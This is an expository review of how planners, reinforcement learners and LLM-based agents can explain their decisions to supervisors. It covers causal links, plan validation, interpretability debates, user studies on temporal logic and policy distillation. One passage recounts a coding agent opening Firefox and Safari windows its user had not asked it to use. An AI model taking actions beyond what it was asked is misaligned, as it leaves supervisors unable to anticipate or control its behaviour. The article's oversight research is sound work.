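# Explaining the decisions of planning and learning agents to human supervisors

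## Planners, learned policies and the people who supervise them

Explainable sequential decision-making is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that studies how people can understand agents that act over many steps. An agent here is any system that picks actions in some environment, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program or a language model that edits software. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) defines sequential decision-making as a series of related decisions over time. Each choice can depend on earlier decisions, current observations and projected future states, and the agent aims to reach a goal or optimise a total reward or cost.

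Feature attribution methods score how much each input contributed to an output. For a program that labels X-rays, which makes one decision per image, a map of the pixels that weighed most can help a doctor understand why it answered "fracture". The same technique is of little help when a robot lowers its torso halfway through an errand. It might correctly show that the torso-height reading and the position of the arm mattered most, but the robot lowered its torso to prepare for what it would do next. Baier and colleagues point out that such scores can show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

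Interest in explanations predates deep networks. Builders of expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, long believed that people wouldn't use a system that couldn't justify its recommendations. A programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, shaped much of the present field. Many of the early advances concerned classifiers, so sequential decisions got less attention than they deserved.

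### A robot that must tuck its arm

Classical planning is the oldest way to build an agent that looks ahead. Someone writes down the task, usually in a language called PDDL, and a program searches for a solution. The description lists the facts that can be true or false, the actions, the starting state and the goal. Each action has a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

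Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give an example small enough to hold in the head. Fetch is a mobile robot with an arm and a torso that goes up and down. Before it drives anywhere it has to tuck the arm and crouch, or it may lose its balance and topple. Three of its actions look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
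|---|---|---|---|
| move from A to B | robot at A, hand tucked, crouched | robot at B | robot at A |
| tuck | none | hand tucked, crouched | nothing |
| crouch | none | crouched | nothing |

Tucking also lowers the torso, because the arm comes to rest on the base, while crouching lowers the torso and leaves the arm where it was. Other actions pick up and put down a block.

At the start, the robot and a block are at location 1 and the robot's hand is empty. The goal is to have the block at location 2. The planner returns a four-step plan: pick up the block, tuck, move to location 2, and put down the block.

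Checking a plan takes only a few rules. A state *s* is the set of facts true at some moment. An action is possible only if *s* contains all its preconditions, and taking it adds the facts it makes true and removes the facts it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one where every goal fact holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan with the lowest possible cost is optimal.

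If every action costs 1, this plan costs 4. Without the tuck, the move is impossible. Replacing the tuck with a crouch doesn't help, because the hand is still not tucked. Crouching and then tucking works, but that plan costs 5. As the table shows, the robot tucked its arm because tucking makes two facts true and the next step requires both. Planning researchers call this connection between steps a causal link, and a program can read it directly from the model.

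The table contains nothing about balance, however. The engineer who wrote the precondition knew that an outstretched arm can tip the robot over, but recorded only that the arm must be tucked. A person who doesn't know about the tipping problem won't realize that the robot needs to tuck its arm, so the tuck will look like a wasted step.

### From plans to learned policies

A fixed list of steps works as long as each action has the expected result. If the wheels may slip or the block may fall, the agent also needs actions for situations outside the plan. A policy covers these situations because it is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

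The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant, so the agent can ignore how it got there. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on:

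V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy.

Planners minimize costs and learning agents maximize rewards, but the difference is mostly one of convention. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) notes that the usual reward problems can be rewritten as problems of reaching a goal at the lowest cost. A policy then reduces to a plan when there is one starting state and nothing happens by chance.

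Fetch also fits this frame. If each action still has a cost of 1 and the robot has just picked up the block, tucking has a Q of 3, because tuck, move and put-down are still to come. Crouching has a Q of 4, because the robot would still have to tuck afterwards. These values rank the actions correctly, and an agent that follows them behaves exactly as the planner does. But a supervisor who sees only the values learns that tucking is better without learning that the robot has to tuck before it can move.

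In reinforcement learning the agent gets such numbers from experience. It tries actions, observes the rewards and adjusts, usually without a written model of the task. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it shifts the entry for the pair just tried towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current table.

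A table quickly becomes too large, since thirty facts that can each be true or false already make more than a billion states. Deep Q-learning therefore replaces the table with a deep network, a many-layered function with learned numbers called weights, which takes in a state and outputs estimates. Núñez-Molina and colleagues stress that the network generalises to states the agent has never met. The drawback is that a single weight doesn't belong to any particular state, unlike a table entry, which belongs to one state and one action.

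Reinforcement learning is a way of learning what to do, and a deep network can store what has been learned, so an engineer can use both. The combination is called deep reinforcement learning. Many of the explanation methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) exist because the policy is stored in a network.

Planning also does not guarantee a readable model. Some planners use a black box that returns the next state for any state and action, without a list of preconditions. AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, searches ahead using hand-written rules of the game and guides the search with a deep network trained by playing. Its successor, MuZero, also learns the model it uses to search. Conversely, some reinforcement learners store their knowledge in a readable form, as decision trees over named objects and relations.

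For a supervisor, the important distinction is between an explicit model of the task, which a person can inspect, and knowledge held in learned weights. AlphaZero uses both the explicit rules of the game and a trained network. Anyone who knows the rules can check that its move was legal, but it is much harder to find out why the network rated the resulting position so highly.

### Agents built on language models

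Most agents that people supervise at work in late 2026 are language models with access to tools. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes the basic loop. At each turn the model writes a thought and then an action, both based on the text so far (the context). If the action calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, the tool's output goes into the context and the next turn begins. A finishing action ends the run and delivers the answer.

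A language model that calls tools is a policy in the sense above. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a whole tool call as one action and the history of actions and observations as the state. Developers increasingly train such models by reinforcement learning over entire tasks. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the older practice of rewarding single replies, which they describe as a one-step decision process. They also divide an agent's actions into text, which does not change the outside world, and tool actions, which fetch information or change something.

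That split makes supervision awkward because people can read the text, but it is the tool actions that have consequences. If Fetch ran on a language model, it might write that it should tuck its arm before driving, and the sentence would look just like a step in a plan. The classical planner displays the steps that its search produced from the planning model, whereas nothing in the language model's loop forces the next action to agree with the sentence before it.

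Agents also now work at a larger scale. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep until an event wakes them, work through a task without direct supervision, save some notes and go back to sleep. The record of each session is a transcript of messages and tool calls. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers often run several coding agents at once, and that its systems can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help.

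*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a thousand agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. Each agent had a command line and a file editor, and all of them shared one database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, at a pace no human could have matched.

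### Approving, watching, reviewing

The supervisor of such an agent is often its user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person who wants the work done usually also has to grant permissions and catch mistakes. An explanation that suits one of these three roles may be useless for another.

Before the run, the supervisor decides whether to approve a plan by judging whether its steps will reach the goal without doing anything objectionable on the way. Fetch's four-step plan is easy to check, but a coding agent's plan is a page of prose that leaves out most of the detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a low-level command. Developers still put a lot of work into this stage. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they drafted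 plans with their agents to expose hidden assumptions, then kept the plan in view throughout the run because they did not trust the agents to hold on to it.

During the run, the supervisor watches and may step in. The supervisor's questions are about single actions, and there is little time to answer them. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking a coding agent to find out why a stray scrollbar had appeared in a dialog. He wandered off and came back to see the machine opening a Firefox window and navigating to the dialog. Then a Safari window opened. Willison had not told the agent to use a browser. Presumably the browser was for examining the scrollbar on a rendered page, so a later step would have explained why the agent opened it. But a supervisor has to decide whether to stop the agent before that later step arrives.

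Having a supervisor watch everything an agent does defeats the purpose of delegating to it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each item, she would be back to handling the correspondence herself. They draw on Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which came out of work on automated machinery and gives the supervisor five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. They argue that the more autonomous the agent is, the more of the supervisor's useful work consists of giving instructions beforehand and inspecting the results afterwards.

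Supervisors who review a run after it ends have time and a full record, but the record may be enormous. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who talked about review more than any other form of oversight and rarely watched an agent in real time. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company. The researchers suspect that the developers rarely watched because they had cut their tasks into small pieces, so runs were short and a glance was enough. That explanation does not apply to agents that run for hours, though a supervisor with several sessions open has other reasons not to watch.

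### What there is to explain

Suppose the Fetch robot topples over on its way to location 2, and the person reviewing the run wants to know why. Baier and colleagues distinguish between explanations of the agent's decisions, of the algorithm that made them, and of the environment as the agent represents it.

An explanation of an agent's decisions covers the agent's actions, the states it passed through or expected, and whatever influenced them, such as the goal or a human instruction. It might show, for example, that the next step in the plan after picking up the block was moving. For learning agents, Saulières further divides these explanations into those of a single action, a particular run and the whole policy.

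An explanation of the algorithm describes how the planner searches or, for a learning agent, how the agent explored during training and determined which earlier actions had led to rewards. It is mainly useful to engineers. In the toppling case, it would probably show that the planner worked correctly, since it found the best plan under its model.

The fault would then lie in the robot's model of its environment, where somebody had left the tuck out of the preconditions for moving. With a planner, the reviewer can find the omission and add the missing precondition. A policy learned without a model has no list of preconditions to check. Its designers can show the reviewer the reward function and the training simulator, which may well contain the mistake, but what the agent learned from them is spread across the weights.

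## Why symbolic planning models are called interpretable

Researchers call symbolic planning models interpretable mainly because a reviewer can open one and find a missing precondition. Núñez-Molina and colleagues make the usual argument that symbolic planners keep their knowledge in a logic-based language people can read and produce a list of named actions, whereas a deep reinforcement learner's answer is in the weights of a network. They add that people may need to be experts to read the language. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) quotes a bolder claim by workshop organisers, who called model-based methods "arguably better suited" to explanation than black-box learning methods.

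The trouble is that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning, so the claim may be true in one sense and false in another.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and argued that anyone making this claim should first define the term. He was writing about programs that learn to classify or predict, but his distinctions also apply to agents.

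A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has a plain meaning, such as a decision tree node that covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. These meanings can still mislead. For example, the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy.

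Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, was about training. Fitting a linear model provably leads to a single solution, but nobody can guarantee beforehand that training a deep network will work on a new problem. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead use the term to mean that people can inspect the procedure a finished model uses to turn an input into an output. This meaning suits planners better because a classical planner doesn't need training. Its algorithm is the search, and several standard search methods are proven to return an optimal plan if any plan exists.

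The term "simulatability" also blurs the difference between following one decision and understanding the whole model, which is important to supervisors. A decision tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a million endpoints. A person can follow any single case in twenty steps, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

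In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested this by training roughly 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and tiny networks, to imitate large networks. They rewrote policies as plain Python programs with every operation spelled out, then measured how long each program took to choose an action and its size in bytes. On simple control tasks, the trees chose actions faster, but a small network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Running time is only a stand-in for a reader's effort, so finding out whether people can follow trees and formulas requires experiments with people.

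### The argument for planners

The case for calling symbolic planners interpretable has four premises:

1. Each symbol in the model has a stated meaning.
2. The model is separate from the search, so a supervisor can justify an action without retracing how the planner found it.
3. A machine can check the justification.
4. People can follow it.

A justification need not describe the search that produced the plan. To see why Fetch tucks, the supervisor needs only the four-step plan and the model, because the causal links follow from those two alone.

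A causal link, such as the one between the tuck and the move, holds only if no step in between makes the required fact false. Lindner and Olz describe how to compute the links of any finished plan in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*. For each precondition of each step, the program searches backwards for the nearest step that makes the fact true. If it finds none, the fact must have held from the start. The program treats the goal as a last step whose preconditions are the goal facts.

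The move requires both "hand tucked" and "crouched", and the tuck makes both true, so two links run from the tuck to the move. Another runs from the move to putting down the block, which requires the robot to be at location 2, and one more runs from putting down the block to the goal. *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users* (Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues, 2012) turns such a chain into a formal proof. The plan needs the step of putting down the block because it achieves the goal. It needs the move because the robot must be at location 2 to put the block down, and it needs the tuck because the tuck makes the move possible.

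A plan validator does a humbler job, which is to replay the plan and check each step against the model. VAL, a validator built for the third International Planning Competition, checks that every step is possible and that the goal holds at the end. If it finds a flaw, it also advises the user on how to fix it. For Fetch, with the obvious preconditions for picking up and putting down, the replay looks like this:

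| Step | Facts it requires | Facts true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | robot at 1, block at 1, hand empty |
| pick up block | robot at 1, block at 1, hand empty | robot at 1, holding block |
| tuck | none | robot at 1, holding block, hand tucked, crouched |
| move from 1 to 2 | robot at 1, hand tucked, crouched | robot at 2, holding block, hand tucked, crouched |
| put down block | robot at 2, holding block | robot at 2, block at 2, hand empty, hand tucked, crouched |

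Every required fact appears in the row above, and the last row contains the goal. Without the tuck, the validator stops at the move and reports two missing facts. The check works equally well on a plan from a search program, a person or a language model. It can't show that the plan is optimal, because that also depends on the other possible plans.

### Misleading names and mistaken models

A symbol's formal meaning comes from where it appears in the model. "Tuck" is defined as the action that makes "hand tucked" and "crouched" true, and the planner would return the same plan if an engineer renamed it "action 17". The English word is there for human readers, most of whom would take it to mean only folding the arm. The imaginary user in Chakraborti and colleagues' Fetch example believes this too, so in the user's version of the model, tucking doesn't move the torso. If someone then told this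 user that the robot must crouch before it drives, the four-step plan would look wrong because it contains no crouch action. Reading the definitions instead of the labels prevents this misunderstanding, but it becomes tedious when a model has three hundred actions rather than three.

A reader who understands every symbol still learns only what the engineer wrote down. If the model lacks a precondition for moving, as it did when Fetch toppled, the validator can pass every step of a plan that makes the robot fall. Any mistake in the model also carries over into proofs based on it. Seegebarth and colleagues write that users can always feel certain about their system's explanations because each one is provably correct with respect to the planner, but such a proof would be a poor reason for confidence on the warehouse floor.

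Baier and colleagues raise the related open question of how to account for events that the model did not capture at all, such as unforeseen side effects.

### When a causal link is a bad reason

Causal links can also justify a step that does nothing. Suppose the plan contains a needless crouch right after the tuck. The program searches backward from the move for the nearest step that makes "crouched" true, finds the crouch, and records a link. The crouch then has the same kind of justification as the tuck, although the torso was already down. The validator passes this five-step plan as well. Lindner and Olz avoid the problem by assuming that plans contain no superfluous steps. A program can test this assumption by deleting each step in turn and validating what is left.

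Treating causal links as purposes can produce a subtler error, even when a plan has no wasted steps. For example, a robot has to serve a can of coke from a fridge that holds only one can, and leave coke in the fridge afterwards. Serving empties the fridge and refilling requires an empty fridge, so a causal link runs from serving to refilling. A program that treats this link as a purpose will wrongly report that the robot serves the coke in order to refill the fridge.

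Sometimes a step has a clear reason, but the model contains no link between the two. For example, a robot that passes too close to someone and then apologises could have apologised at any time, so the apology has no precondition that ties it to the passing. Lindner and Olz propose a counterfactual test for such cases. A fact demands a step if, had the fact been false at that moment, the robot could have reached the goal without that step, using only the remaining steps of the plan. By this test, the empty fridge demands the refill, and passing too close demands the apology. The model contains the information needed for these better explanations, but a program has to work them out because people can't read them directly from a table of actions.

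Justifying a plan without describing the search can also omit why the planner chose it over other plans. Many planners guide their search with a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, and engineers can train a deep network to supply it. The resulting plan is as easy to check as any other. But if several plans would have worked, the planner may have returned this one because of the network's estimates, which aren't in the planning model. A supervisor can check whether the plan is sound without knowing about those estimates, but an engineer needs to know about them to understand why the planner keeps returning inefficient plans.

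### Plans with hundreds of steps

A justification that is easy for a machine to check can still be hard for people to follow. Fetch's plan fits in a table, but Seegebarth and colleagues note that large plans may have hundreds of steps, and that explaining a single step may then involve dozens of causal links. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes certificates proving that a task has no solution. These can help engineers debug, but they can be so complicated that they aren't meant for end users.

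Planning researchers answer this well by explaining the plan at a coarser level. The planner of Seegebarth and colleagues can start from a broad task and replace it with more detailed ones until only executable steps remain. In their example, a user emails a photo from a phone by opening the album, selecting the picture, pressing "send by email", choosing a recipient and pressing "send". The first two steps make up the broader task of displaying the picture, and the other three make up the task of sending it.

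A user who is emailing a picture and asks why she has to open the album can get a detailed or a short answer. The detailed answer is that she has to open the album to select a picture, and has to select a picture before she can email it. The short answer is that displaying the picture makes it possible to send it. The short answer groups steps into broad tasks, and each task keeps only the links between its own steps and steps outside it. "Picture selected" is kept because it links displaying to sending, while "recipient set" is left out because it only links steps within sending.

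In *User-Centered Planning*, Bercher, Höller and colleagues argue that people plan much as hierarchical planners do, by refining complex tasks step by step and considering what causes what. But unless a program can learn the hierarchy from recorded runs by experts, someone has to write it, which Núñez-Molina and colleagues say takes substantial time. Coarse explanations can also become so short that the user learns nothing from them.

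Another reply is to explain one step at a time, without explaining the rest of the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from lending. A model may contain hundreds of separate grounds for refusing a loan, but an applicant who meets one needs to see only that one, because it is enough for a refusal. Short explanations like this suit a supervisor watching single actions, but they are less useful to someone approving a long plan, where the harmful step may be one that nobody thought to ask about.

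### Networks with every weight on view

People often call deep networks black boxes. Rudin points out that the term can mean either a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. A network with published weights is a black box only in the first sense, since anyone can look up every number in it and, in principle, compute its output by hand. At one multiplication a second, even a network with a million weights, which is tiny by current standards, would take more than eleven days to choose a single action if it used each weight once.

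After eleven days the person would have the right action but no reason for it, which is a bigger problem than the delay. An engineer decided what "hand tucked" meant before the planner ran, but nobody assigns a meaning to a weight, because training sets the number according to whether it improves the output. A network could learn that tucking is worth more than crouching without any single weight that represents the arm. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) observe in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the internal representations learned systems develop may not translate directly into human vocabulary, whereas an explanation requires a vocabulary that both sides share.

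A neural network may well compute something that corresponds to "hand tucked" even though nobody has labelled it, and researchers have found readable plans inside some networks. Lipton also sees an advantage in networks' inputs, which are usually raw or lightly processed, so people can understand them. A linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform as well, and its parts then lose their plain meaning. So it is fair to complain only that networks come without labels for what their parts mean, and that a supervisor who wants those labels has to do research to get them.

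### Rudin's case for readable models

Engineers often respond by training a second, simpler model to imitate the network and reading that instead. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions they should build a readable model in the first place. If the imitation matched the network perfectly, nobody would need the network. Any mismatch makes some explanations wrong, so with 90 per cent agreement, one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which.

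Even when the two models produce the same outputs, they may use different information to do so. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could have produced those scores without using race.

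She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more from reading the results to find and correct errors in the data. She therefore suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box where an equally good readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) presents a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely qualify.

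Most of this evidence concerns single predictions from tables of meaningful data, and agents are a harder case. Kohler and colleagues found that simplifying a policy up to a point did not reduce its performance in a lunar landing task, and that a tree offered the best trade-off between simplicity and performance in the video game Pong. In Seaquest, a game whose state takes 180 numbers to describe, none of their compact policies reached the target score. Some other readable policy might reach it, but the result counts against any general claim that policies can be made readable without losing performance. They also criticise a later result, co-authored by Rudin, that small trees can solve certain mazes optimally, objecting that a policy is not interpretable just because it is a tree.

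Lipton worries about the opposite mistake, that developers might win doctors' trust with a transparent model and so delay a more accurate one that would help patients more.

Rudin's argument about imitations applies only when a second model imitates the first. A causal link is part of the planner's own model, so it can be incomplete without being false, and the same is true of her example of the refused loan. With networks, the difficulty is finding parts that are both accurate and short enough to read. Her rule would allow a language model that edits software, because no readable model does that work equally well.

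### The cost of writing the model by hand

Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations employ nobody who can build them. She argues that in high-stakes work an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Planners require a different kind of labour, because someone has to write a description of the world.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of symbolic methods. Some tasks are hard or even impossible to put into logic. Their example is a complex physics simulator, which nobody could describe well in PDDL. Actions with uncertain results require a more elaborate language, which people have to design, whereas a deep network can often handle such complications with minor changes. Programs can learn action models from data, but not if the data are scarce or the environment is too complex. Besides being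 readable, a symbolic description lets planners compute some of their best heuristics, so they often find solutions more efficiently.

The same researchers suggest writing down only what the task depends on and leaving whatever is hard to describe to a network. For Fetch, this could mean symbolic rules for when to tuck the arm and a network that steers the wheels. A supervisor could then look up why the robot tucked its arm before driving off, but not why it swerved on the way, because the network's weights would determine the steering.

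## Whether people can follow trees, programs and logical formulas

The last premise in the case for planners is that people can follow the justification, but researchers have seldom tested this on people. The most direct tests concern temporal logic, a related kind of symbolic representation. A formula in temporal logic gives conditions that an agent's behaviour must meet over time. Engineers use such formulas to constrain robots and to describe what robots have learned.

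Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with words such as "interpretable". They found 25 that claimed people could understand the formulas. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, but none used that research in its method. None asked anyone besides its authors to interpret a formula.

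### One formula in words

The "STL" in the title stands for signal temporal logic, in which two operators do most of the work. G means that a condition holds at every moment in a stretch of time, and F means that it holds at some moment in that stretch. Siu and colleagues quote the following formula, which a program had learned from data, as a simple case:

φ = (φ₁ and φ₂) or (not φ₁ and φ₃)

- φ₁ = G[470, 491] (z < 1.69)
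- φ₂ = G[473, 490] (v ≥ 3.31)
- φ₃ = F[473, 491] (y < 10.54)

Here z, v and y are measurements that change over time, and a behaviour can satisfy the formula in two ways. In the first, z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 while v stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. In the second, z reaches 1.69 at some point between 470 and 491, and y is below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. A patient reader can work out this translation in a few minutes, but it is much harder to see what kind of behaviour the formula allows.

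### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues tested whether people can follow logical formulas, using 62 participants and a simple grid game. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. A specification in signal temporal logic (STL) limited the paths blue could take, and participants had to decide whether every path it allowed would win.

Suppose a specification requires blue to be at the flag at some moment in the first twenty steps and at home at some moment in the ten steps after that. Many paths that satisfy it win the game. But a path can also meet both conditions and lose because blue runs into a red player on the way, so the specification is invalid. An engineer could fix this by adding a requirement that blue stay clear of red at every moment.

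Participants chose among three answers: valid, invalid because blue could lose, and invalid because no path could meet the conditions. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would average 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would average 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

People tended to judge specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. In a real review, this mistake would let a dangerous specification through.

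Unfamiliar symbols don't seem to explain the low scores. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Participants more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score somewhat higher. But the thirteen who rated themselves as familiar were about as confident when wrong as when right.

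### Drawing paths before answering

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's performance with active learning, in which students work with the material instead of just reading it. Their 55 participants judged each specification for a simpler game as either valid or invalid. In the game, blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of red.

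A control group answered without drawing paths. The other participants had to draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or a losing path before answering "invalid". For some of these participants, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
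| Drew paths, no checks | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, software checked them | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had fewer than twenty people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. It also lasted only one session, whereas active learning in classrooms often runs for a semester or more.

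Some participants misunderstood the specifications, since 34 per cent of the unchecked paths broke them. But even participants who understood the conditions could answer wrongly. When the specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied the conditions. Presumably these participants had drawn three winning paths and concluded that blue would always win. A single losing path that satisfied the conditions would have shown them otherwise. One participant found a good way to look for such a path, by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate such awkward cases and show them to the reviewer.

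This time people were not significantly worse at judging invalid specifications, so the lean towards "valid" may depend on the details of the task.

A computer can check every path in a game like this, but Hurley and colleagues asked people because winning was a stand-in for wishes that are hard to write in logic, such as that a robot should watch out for nearby cyclists. Someone has to judge whether the written conditions capture the wish, and a computer can't do that if the conditions are all it has.

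People do better when the question is narrower. In a user study in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants without any training in logic did well at matching formal queries about an agent's behaviour to English descriptions. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which logic students and researchers judged whether a single sequence of states satisfied a formula. Those participants scored higher than those in the capture-the-flag study, but they also had more training and fewer answers to choose from.

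A supervisor can compare Fetch's four-step plan with the rules one step at a time, because the plan is a single behaviour. To approve a set of rules or a policy, the supervisor has to judge everything the agent might do under it, which is closer to what the capture-the-flag players found so hard.

### Copying a network into a tree

Distillation means training a simpler model, often a decision tree, to imitate a network. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is to run the network, record its action in each state it visits, and fit a tree to these records.

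The tree will make some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to states that the network never visits. If the network steers Fetch down the middle of every aisle, a tree that drifts slightly to the left will end up beside a shelf, where it has no examples of how to get back.

DAgger, a method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2010, collects the missing examples. Kohler and colleagues describe the loop as follows:

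1. Run the network and record the states it visits, together with its action in each.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Run the tree and record the states that it visits. For each one, look up the action that the network would have taken there.
4. Add these to the earlier records, fit a new tree to all of them, and return to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the engineer keeps the last tree. The training data for Fetch's tree now includes examples of what to do beside the shelf, because step 3 took Fetch there. In the experiments by Kohler and colleagues, policies copied with DAgger earned more reward than those copied by behaviour cloning.

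VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, also considers how much each mistake would cost. It gives every recorded state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Each state's weight is the gap between the value of the state and the value of the worst action there. In an empty corridor, the best action might be worth −3 and the worst −4, so the weight is 1. At the top of a staircase, the best action might also be worth −3 but the worst −100, so the weight is 97. A small tree can't match the network everywhere, and the weights favor trees that match it at the staircase. Calculating the weights requires estimates of Q, which some reinforcement-learning methods don't produce.

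The copy can also be a short program. Verma and colleagues (2018) search for a program that behaves like a trained network, using the network to guide the search. Their programs make decisions by comparing weighted sums of the inputs with thresholds. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out that researchers in this area usually show a few programs and call them interpretable. They think people can probably read programs like those of Verma and colleagues when they are small and have few inputs, but not when they are deep and have many. They add that a neural network is itself a program in a language for stacking layers, so a policy isn't readable just because it is a program.

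### What the copy loses

Fidelity is the degree to which a copy agrees with the original. The simplest measure is the share of states in which both choose the same action:

fidelity = (number of states where the actions match) / (number of states compared)

A high fidelity score can be misleading if most decisions are routine. Bashir and colleagues compared programs that play MicroRTS, a strategy game. Two programs picked at random from the same collection chose the same action 73 per cent of the time. Workers gather resources under almost any strategy, so programs with very different battle plans can agree on most actions. A fidelity of 80 per cent in this game would therefore be only slightly higher than the agreement between two randomly chosen programs.

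The score also depends on which states the engineer compares. If those states all come from the network's own runs, a tree can score well and still fail beside the shelf.

Researchers can also judge a copy by how well it performs. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied ten trained networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, the endpoints where a tree gives its action. Most trees received about as much reward as their networks. But the trees for two simulated legged robots did much worse, with one receiving 5,023 compared with its network's 8,898, and the other 1,815 compared with 3,917.

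In one version of a lunar landing task, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. If engineers deploy the tree in place of the network, they get a better lander, and anyone who reads the tree is reading the agent itself. But if they keep the network running and use the tree only to explain it, the difference in scores is a problem, because it means the tree behaves differently from the agent it is supposed to explain. Rudin's objection to imitations applies to this second use.

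A tree with 1,024 leaves would be far too long to read even if it copied the policy perfectly, so Ringer and Tokic also pruned their trees. Their most successful method removes the branches that the policy visits least, runs the smaller tree, and keeps the change only if the average reward has not fallen too far. In another version of the landing task, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while its reward fell from 237 to 206, still above the 200 needed to count as solving the task. However, an intermediate tree with 116 leaves had a reward of only 138.

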